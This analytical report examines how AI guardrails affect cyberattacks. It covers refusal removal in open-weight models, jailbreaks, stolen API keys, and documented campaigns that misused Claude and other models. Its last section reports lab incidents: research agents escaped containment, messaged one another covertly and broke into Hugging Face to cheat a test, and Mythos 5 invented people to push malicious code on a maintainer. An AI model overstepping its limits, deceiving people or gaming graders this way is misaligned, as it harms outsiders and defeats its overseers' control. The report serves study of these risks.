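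Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a harder test, FrontierCyber, which asks for open-ended vulnerability research on real targets. Kimi K3 made progress on it but never developed a finding far enough to prove an effect on security. Lawfare cites an evaluation of an earlier Kimi model from January, which was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than closed models released one to two months before it. Lawfare adds that researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, so a model's score may understate what skilled people can later do with it.

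On AISI's short tasks, which include some vulnerability research, the open-weight models trailed by four to five months. That is only a rough estimate of their lag in finding flaws, since the tasks mix finding flaws with exploiting them. The lag matters less for finding flaws because Anthropic lets anyone search source code for them with Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. An attacker needs an open-weight model mainly to search compiled programs or to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

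### Why refusals don't last in a downloaded model

Zhipu said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It also temporarily withheld the weights on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, believed no Chinese developer had publicly done this before.

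The only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is its refusal training. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against guarded Claude models.

An attacker may not need a jailbreak to get help from GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the 30 requests CAISI sent it with a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked for exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks without any malicious framing. Its training had taught it to react to users' stated intent, which a criminal can leave out.

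Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals. One method is abliteration, which means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. CAISI therefore treats its results from prompting as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Once one person has altered the model, others can download the copy. Le Fil IA reports that unlocked copies of GLM-5.3 were already circulating in September.

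Moonshot has tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It has since published the model's full weights, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

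This should be harder to undo than a refusal, because there is no hidden skill to unlock. But it may not remove much hacking ability, because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which Moonshot wants to keep. Someone with enough computing power could also train the model further on the missing material. Independent tests comparing K3.1 Pro with K3 would show how well the method worked.

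The Chinese government may also slow the next release. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover downloadable general-purpose models, the lag could grow for reasons unrelated to technical progress.

### What it takes to run one

The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or numerical weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, so an attacker would need about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, just to load the model. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation required but not the memory.

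An attacker can rent such chips. If each chip hypothetically cost $3 an hour, 20 would cost $60 an hour, which would deter a teenager but not a ransomware gang. Smaller models cost much less to run. Le Fil IA reports that the light "Flash" version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, at Zhipu's prices for using the model on its own servers.

Open-weight models are generally cheap for what they do. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can spend the savings on more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

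chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10. If the rates from these small samples are accurate, four attempts with Kimi K3 would have a 34% chance of at least one success, slightly higher than the 30% chance for one attempt with Mythos Preview.

Retrying works best for writing exploits, because attackers can practise on their own copy of the software and a failure wastes only computing time. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the victim. Reliability therefore matters most after the break-in, where Irregular still sees the closed models' main advantage. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models had started to do so only in early 2026, but they stay on track more reliably during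 long operations and recover better from setbacks.

Attackers also need skill and tools, since somebody has to set up the model, choose targets and use what it produces. This may be one reason why GLM-5.3 had caused no publicly known disaster by 6 October. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, as saying that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

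This evidence is fairly weak, though. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that every operation it covers was discovered through the attackers' own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring. Attackers who run a model themselves and make no such mistakes may never appear in the record.

### Stolen keys

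Programs connect to a hosted model with an API key, a long password that the provider also uses to identify whom to bill. Developers often store keys in configuration files, and thieves look for those files on badly secured servers. Check Point describes one operation that collected more than 30,000 such files and searched specifically for keys to AI services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral.

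Stealing a key takes little skill once someone has built the scanner. The thief doesn't have to register, somebody else pays, and the provider's records show the wrong customer. But the provider still receives every request and runs its classifiers, so a stolen key helps an attacker get around account checks and bans more than it helps them avoid refusals.

Monitoring doesn't always work quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

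A trusted-access member's key would be far more valuable to an attacker, because it could come with fewer safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. That is encouraging, but it covers only what Anthropic detected. A suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos surfaced during the June dispute and remains unconfirmed.

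Criminals could also buy keys or verified accounts from whoever obtained them. Check Point documents the theft of keys but not a trade in them, and expects the thieves to use the keys for later attacks. A resold account would look much like a stolen key to the provider, except that an account opened for resale has no honest owner who might notice unexpected charges.

### Services that hide the model

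Some criminals sell access to AI without revealing where it comes from. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Xanthorox, a service advertised to criminals as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Its customers pay for access and don't have to bypass the safeguards themselves.

EvilTokens, a phishing service, builds jailbroken AI models into its product. Its customers steal access to email accounts, and the service then reads the messages, picks out payment details and drafts fraudulent emails in the victim's style. Customers need no knowledge of AI because the operators wrote the jailbreak once for everyone, and Check Point notes that customers never see it.

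EvilTokens uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for translation, which looks harmless, and sends the riskiest writing to open-weight Llama models hosted by a company called Groq. Check Point interprets this split as a way to avoid OpenAI's closer monitoring. Open-weight models on rented servers therefore fall between closely monitored models and those attackers run themselves, because the host could still see and stop the abuse if it looked.

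A service like this is a single point of failure, because a model provider that finds the operator's account can cut off every customer at once. But the operator can restore service for all of them by switching to another model. EvilTokens stayed online after researchers exposed it, and added AI features faster than before.

### Copying a model and stealing its weights

Distillation would give a rival its own copy of some of a model's abilities. Google found one campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected that reasoning. The distillation attempts Google saw came mostly from private companies and researchers, which makes sense because the answers are useful only to someone who can train a large model.

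Anthropic reported one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. A developer can see and interrupt this kind of copying only while the rival is still collecting answers from its model.

Classifiers may limit what a model distilled from a guarded one learns. If the guarded model won't write exploits, its answers contain few to learn from, though they may still teach coding and reasoning. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing exploits than the American models. Zhipu's progress with GLM-5.3 a few weeks later shows that any such limit doesn't hold back open-weight developers for long, whatever their methods.

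Stealing the weights would give an attacker the model's full ability, including what the classifiers withhold, and the developer could do nothing about it. The thief would have to get many gigabytes of closely guarded files out of the company unnoticed and find the hardware to run them, so the most plausible thief is a state or a well-placed employee. In 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks, but stolen weights would be more valuable now. On ExploitBench, stolen Mythos 5.1 weights would produce more than four times as many exploits as GLM-5.3, which is free.

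### What criminals choose

Check Point's record of criminal forums shows users arguing about which models to use. One recommends commercial models, saying that they are effective and their restrictions are easy to remove. Another advises running open-source models at home to avoid monitoring. Others share lists of uncensored services and ways to hide their identity from providers. More advanced criminals use commercial models where they can and open or uncensored ones where the commercial models restrict them. They also split a job into smaller requests that look less suspicious.

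Attackers' efforts to avoid safeguards suggest that the safeguards hinder them. Someone who moves to a weaker model to avoid monitoring loses some ability, and someone who splits up a job loses time. The user who recommends self-hosting worries about being watched rather than refused, which fits Saxe's view that monitoring does more than refusals to keep attackers away from hosted models.

We can't judge from the forum posts how large these costs are. Check Point shows only a handful of posts, mostly from less skilled users, and criminals may exaggerate how easily they get past restrictions, especially if they sell jailbreaks. Some criminals choose open-weight models for other reasons. EvilTokens, for example, uses a small Llama model to read thousands of emails because it is cheap.

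The posts also date from March and April, before GLM-5.3 was released. At that time, a criminal who followed the advice to self-host got a model that could hardly complete a browser exploit. By September, a criminal following the same advice could get one that completed them about half as often as Opus 5 with its safeguards off.

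## What recorded attacks show about guardrails

If safeguards reduce attacks, records of real attacks should show it, perhaps as fewer break-ins or as attackers who gave up. Much of the public record comes from AI companies, which can see their users' requests and publish reports about some of the people they ban.

### The 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts, and the study left out those whose activity Anthropic couldn't describe in enough detail. Guru and colleagues matched the rest to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations.

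Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that 560 of the 832 users (67.3%) used AI to prepare for attacks, such as by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

Over the year, attackers increasingly used Claude inside networks they had already breached. Between the first and second six months, account discovery (finding valid accounts on such a network) rose by 8.9%, automated data theft rose by 6.2%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are small, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

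The risk ratings changed far more, with the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rising from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded, so someone who wrote working malware and never used it could still get a high score. Scores may also have risen because better models contributed more to the same kinds of attack.

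Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. To see how much better it would have to be to explain all of it, imagine that 600 low-risk and 400 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year:

| Half of the year | Low-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 of 600 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 33% |
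| Second | 120 of 600 (20%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 56% |

In this example the attackers don't change, but Anthropic gets about two and a half times better at catching the higher-risk ones, while its detection of the others stays the same. That would be a large improvement for six months, so some of the rise is probably real, but the study can't show how much.

Next year's figures may be even harder to interpret because Anthropic has used the study to improve its detection of the techniques that go with high scores. The higher-risk share of bans could keep rising even if attackers do nothing new.

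The study also provides little evidence about the blocking that Fable 5 uses. Models as recent as Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked hacking requests, so these attackers mostly faced refusal training and monitoring.

Anthropic gave some of the results to the telecoms company Verizon for its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The report doesn't independently confirm the Anthropic results it uses.

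### An espionage campaign that Anthropic noticed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

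The operators ran several copies of Claude Code at once and gave each one part of the intrusion. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided what data to take.

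The operators had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made up information, such as login details that didn't work.

The operators got past Claude's refusals, but Anthropic's monitoring detected their sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the victims. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so we can't tell how long the group had been using Claude before it was detected.

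The bans may not have ended every intrusion. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some networks. Those teams could keep using that access without Claude.

The public also cannot verify much of this account. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed it because Anthropic did not publish technical traces of the attack, which others could have used to look for the same attackers.

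### The breach of Mexican government bodies

In the next large case, a single person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Researchers recovered files from the attacker's own servers showing that the attacker had typed 1,088 prompts, from which the AI carried out 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt.

SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* lists the federal tax authority, the civil registry, some state governments and Monterrey's water utility among the victims. The attacker used 20 flaws that Claude had identified and took 150 gigabytes of data, including nearly 195 million taxpayer records, more than Mexico's population.

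The attacker used models from two companies. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and the attacker used those results to give Claude new tasks. OpenAI therefore could not have seen the break-ins, and Anthropic could not have seen all of the analysis.

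Claude recognised the first requests as an attack and refused them, but the attacker later got it to comply. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Anthropic investigated the claims of Gambit Security, the startup that uncovered the breach, then stopped the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests Anthropic learned about at least part of the campaign from outsiders. If so, its monitoring failed to stop an attacker who used its own service for about seven weeks.

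Monitoring therefore worked much better against GTG-1002 than it seems to have in Mexico. One reason may be volume. GTG-1002 made thousands of requests at its peak, often several a second, while the Mexican attacker averaged about 20 prompts a day.

### What providers have stopped

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes other campaigns that the company disrupted. A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, targeted 42 organisations, mostly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist's AI agents took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including data on people's political opinions.

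GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. It had Claude look for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. In one month, a single automated workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws that the manufacturers didn't know about. The group used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so it didn't need a Mythos-class model to do useful vulnerability research.

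These cases are evidence that attackers can get a great deal of help from a guarded model. But Anthropic could see the activity, ban the accounts and share what it learned with the authorities, none of which would have been possible if the attackers had used a downloaded model.

We know of one group that tried hard to get a restricted model. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had been attacking hotel-booking and financial companies before it turned to the AI industry, where it attacked about 30 companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the group wanted an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get one, all of which failed.

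This is some of the best field evidence for restricting access, because it shows that criminals wanted the model and couldn't get it. It doesn't show that the restriction reduced their attacks, since they stole AI keys from one of the companies and used them to keep attacking it and others.

Anthropic's finding of no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models is weaker evidence than it first appears. The public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers. Anthropic may also need weeks to detect and investigate a campaign. Attackers were already succeeding with older models and familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched systems, so many had little reason to try Fable 5.

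In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a clearer example of a refusal. A Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week. Gemini refused to create the capabilities that Google's policies forbid, and Google disabled the group's accounts. Before that, the group had used Gemini to fix its code and do research. The refusals may have slowed the group, or it may have got the forbidden tools elsewhere.

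OpenAI's latest misuse report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, is about propaganda campaigns rather than hacking, so it doesn't help show how guardrails affect cyberattacks.

### Attacks found by other means

AI companies also learn about attacks that didn't use their models. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned to attack many targets at once through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker didn't yet know about. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit it. The code read like a textbook example and included a made-up severity score. But Google didn't think the criminals had used Gemini, in which case Gemini's safeguards couldn't have stopped them. Google warned the software's maker, and the warning may have prevented the attack.

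In November, Google reported what it believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run from start to finish. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system, exploit_agent, compared popular software before and after each patch to work out what the patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it. The victims' data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

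The system used both frontier models and models on the attackers' own machines. The frontier developers could have monitored their share of the work, but only the attackers could monitor the rest. Google found the system because the attackers had left a server exposed to the internet, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Neither account specifies which model did which tasks, so we can't tell whether safeguards on the frontier models made any difference.

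Another exposed server revealed Bissa Scanner, an operation that had broken into more than 900 systems. Its operator used Claude to understand and repair the scanning software and to decide which victims were most valuable. Much of this work would have looked like ordinary programming, and Check Point Research found no sign of a jailbreak.

| Campaign | AI used | What the AI did | How it came to light |
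|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude Code | 80–90% of the tactical work | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Mexican breach | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | About 75% of remote commands, plus data analysis | Files on the attacker's servers |
| Bissa Scanner | Claude | Maintained the scanner and ranked victims | An exposed server |
| exploit_agent | Frontier and self-hosted models | The whole attack | An exposed server |

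Three of these four campaigns became known because outsiders obtained the attackers' files, and Markovic writes that the automated attack tools now in use are fast but leave many traces. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless, noisy attacks.

Banning attackers after the fact achieves less as attacks get faster. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's research in which AI agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. A provider that takes a day to notice such a campaign is too late to stop it and can only prevent the next one.

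Microsoft's annual report for July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026) also describes AI as speeding up both attack and defence. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, writes that AI has cut the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes, and that Microsoft thinks attackers now have the advantage. This speed is a reason to prefer safeguards that block a request immediately, though it doesn't show how many attacks such safeguards have stopped.

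### Why bans don't count prevented attacks

To find out how many attacks safeguards prevent, we would need to know what attackers would have done without them:

attacks prevented = attacks without safeguards − attacks with safeguards

Providers can't observe the first number and see only part of the second, but they can count bans. In an invented example, a provider bans 1,000 accounts in a year. Of those users, 500 would have failed anyway, 400 move to another model and carry on, and 100 give up attacks that would have succeeded. The 1,000 bans therefore prevented 100 attacks. The provider may also have prevented attacks that it can't count, because some criminals never open an account for fear of monitoring.

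The number of bans also depends on how hard the provider looks:

accounts banned = accounts misused × share the provider catches

A provider that bans 1,000 accounts may have caught half of 2,000 misused accounts or a tenth of 10,000. If it hires more investigators and bans 2,000 accounts the next year, misuse may have doubled, stayed level or fallen.

Adding up several companies' figures doesn't solve this, because one attacker may use models from several companies, as in Mexico, or return with a new account after a ban. Stolen keys make the records even less reliable, because the attacker's requests appear under a customer's name. SecurityBrief US reports a variation in which an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account and ran unauthorised work there.

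Attacks with self-hosted models leave no record with any provider, which could make safeguards look more effective than they are. If the most skilled attackers all moved to open-weight models next year, hosted providers would see fewer serious cases even if the number of serious attacks stayed the same.

Investigators could avoid some of these problems by starting with a random sample of break-ins instead of AI accounts, and trying to establish which models the attackers had used, if any. But an AI's commands look much like a skilled person's, so they would often need the attacker's own files.

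### Three natural experiments

Several events in 2026 changed attackers' access to AI models. Researchers could treat these events as natural experiments and compare attacks with and without that access, but they would need regular counts of attacks to measure the effects.

Google publishes a count of the zero-days that attackers exploit. Otto reports that it averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August. If exploited zero-days occurred independently at an average of 11 a month, fewer than one month in 400 would have 22 or more, so the increase probably wasn't due to chance. But the count includes attacks that didn't use AI, and it can also rise because defenders get better at noticing attacks.

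OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards in the spring. The model nearly matched Mythos Preview on some tests, and AISI had needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak. No obvious catastrophe followed, which is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. But the safeguards may have stopped most attackers, attackers may have had little use for the extra ability, or they may have used it in attacks that nobody traced to the model. We also can't infer from this release what attackers would have done with an unguarded version, or with Mythos Preview, which was about twice as good on ExploitBench.

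Whether a catastrophe occurs is also a poor measure of the effect of GPT-5.5's release, because ordinary attacks could rise by half without one. Two of the available counts cover the months after the release, but neither isolates its effect. Epoch AI counted newly recorded flaws rather than attacks, and Google's totals include attackers who used other models or none. OpenAI could learn more by checking whether the attackers it caught got further with GPT-5.5 than with its earlier models.

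**The weeks without Fable 5.** The public had no access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July. That gap was too short to show whether the model had been helping attackers, in which case attacks might have fallen during those weeks and risen again afterwards. At 11 a month, we would expect six or seven exploited zero-days in 18 days. Even if the suspension had halved that number, we couldn't be confident of the effect, because a count of three or fewer would happen by chance about one time in ten.

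Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension, so not many attackers can have come to depend on it, and they could still use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The suspension might be more useful for studying whether users switch to another model when they lose access to one. Anthropic could check whether users whom the classifiers had blocked on Fable 5 made the same requests to Opus 4.8 once Fable 5 was gone. Its September report covers the weeks of the suspension but doesn't compare them with the weeks before and after.

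The suspension could also show how much defenders lose when they can't use a model. Mythos 5 went offline at the same time, and some American organisations got it back a few days before foreign ones. Researchers could compare how quickly the two groups found and patched flaws, although a few days may be too short to see a difference.

Zhipu's release of the GLM-5.3 weights is the most informative of the three events. It let attackers download, for the first time, a model that wrote browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If unguarded access to that ability greatly increases attacks, the increase should eventually appear in the records of victims and security companies.

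A simple comparison of attacks before and after the release would mislead, because attacks were already increasing. Researchers could instead compare attacks that need the new ability with attacks that don't:

effect of the release = growth in browser attacks − growth in other attacks

Suppose that after the release, monthly browser attacks rose from 10 to 18, while break-ins with stolen passwords rose by 20%, from 200 to 240. If browser attacks had also grown by 20%, they would have reached 12, so the release might account for the other 6. That estimate would be too high if another model or a newly published browser flaw had caused some of the extra attacks, and too low if browser makers had patched faster in response to the release.

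Lambert observed in early October that GLM-5.3 had not been publicly linked to a serious attack, but that was too soon to rule out a delayed effect. The operators of exploit_agent were using self-hosted models in the same quarter, and if they had secured their server, Google might not have known about their attack.

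## Unguarded models inside laboratories and test environments

In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI and the UK's AISI went after real people and organisations that nobody had asked them to attack, whereas the attacks described so far began with someone who wanted to break in. The testers were running versions with the public models' safeguards switched off, so those safeguards made no difference.

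### Why developers and testers run unguarded models

A developer has to know what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. If a guarded model refuses to take a hacking test, its low score doesn't show what a jailbroken copy could do. OpenAI (2026) therefore runs its exploit-writing test without the classifiers it applies to customers, to estimate its models' maximum capability. As a trusted testing partner, UK AISI can also switch off a developer's classifiers. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI also allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

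Developers also use new models internally before their safeguards are finished. Some models never get public safeguards because the developer builds them only for research. A quick check beforehand may not reveal how such a model will behave. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developer intends, before letting it work more widely on the company's systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

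### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to a research model that the company never meant to release. Many copies of the model were running as separate agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and left messages for one another on an internal system. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

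Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Much of this effort went into tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the break-in. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face, for no gain in score, because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it.

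OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message system and other agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the system without realising what the messages meant. The tests resumed, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

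The public account comes partly from three outside researchers, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI made none that mattered to the researchers' conclusions.

### What happened in AISI's test

To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it considered harm narrowly avoided in several cases because human vigilance, rather than a technical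 barrier, had stopped the agent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces Mythos 5's actions to nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. If the runs were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But one agent left accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used, so a single bad run could have led to others.

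AISI had given these agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they hadn't escaped from anything. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in the instructions for some runs made the task look impossible by permitted means. The mistake can't fully explain what happened, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it through general security monitoring on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

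### Would the public classifiers have stopped them?

Classifiers would probably have kept the models from going beyond their permitted work, though mainly by stopping the tests. Hacking tests trigger Fable 5's classifiers so easily that a guarded model would have been unlikely to get far enough with the permitted work to try anything else.

The most direct evidence comes from a separate group of incidents at Anthropic. In July, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests by an outside partner. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic later checked which safeguards would have caught these cases, and OpenAI did something similar for the Hugging Face break-in:

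| Safeguard | What the developer tried it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Anthropic's three cases | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that check Claude Code's unsupervised actions | Anthropic's three cases | Would have blocked two |
| Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's reasoning | Anthropic's three cases | Missed the one involving Mythos 5 |
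| ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software | New runs of ExploitGym | Could cut attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| OpenAI's current monitoring of models' reasoning | The Hugging Face break-in | Would have alerted staff more than a day before it |

The developers ran these checks knowing what had happened, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards work. Neither company's check covers AISI's test. But Mythos 5 also tried to spread malicious code in one of Anthropic's cases, so Fable 5's classifiers would probably have caught the attempt in AISI's test too.

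Leaving those classifiers on would defeat the purpose of the tests, so testers need controls that allow attacks on the practice target and block attacks on anything else. Forescout, a security company, argues that the testers' main failure was weak containment, because they relied on instructions to set limits that their systems didn't enforce. This explanation fits Anthropic's cases well but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI had built a barrier and the agents broke through it using previously unknown flaws. As models get better at finding such flaws, barriers that contained earlier models may not contain newer ones.

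### Why the models attacked

The lack of safeguards explains why nothing stopped the models, but not why they attacked. In AISI's test, the other five models took no such actions in 44 runs under the same conditions. Some of OpenAI's agents read the messages about breaking into Hugging Face and declined to join in.

Anthropic came to place more of the blame on its models. In July, it called its three cases closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) then identified two faults in the models in addition to the security failure: they reasoned towards the conclusion that suited the task, and they were willing to do harm to complete it. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 case to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model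 acknowledged that it might do harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it knew was real, apparently assuming it had permission. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added signs that it did not have permission.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same fault in the AISI case. They simulated the moment before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm somebody, but it still attacked every time it returned to the task. When they added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

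This also matters for trusted access, because some vetted customers use Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers, although AISI stresses that nobody sells the models in the configuration it tested. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But customers who run authorised penetration tests do give it such instructions, so they need firm limits on what the model can reach.

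### Do newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
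| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did. But they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, its score partly measures how often it suspects one:

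observed attack rate = (share of runs without suspicion × attack rate in those runs) + (share of runs with suspicion × attack rate in those runs)

Suppose two hypothetical models attack in 60% of runs when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. The first suspects a test in 2% of runs, so its observed attack rate is 58.8%. The second suspects one in 98% of runs, so its observed rate is 1.2%. The second looks about 50 times safer, but it would be just as dangerous in a real situation that it didn't mistake for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't credit the improvement to better alignment, although they can't rule that out.

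Some of the improvement may be real. Anthropic found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates. But when Anthropic recreated a hacking task with no permitted solution, those two models still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The rate evidently depends heavily on the scenario.

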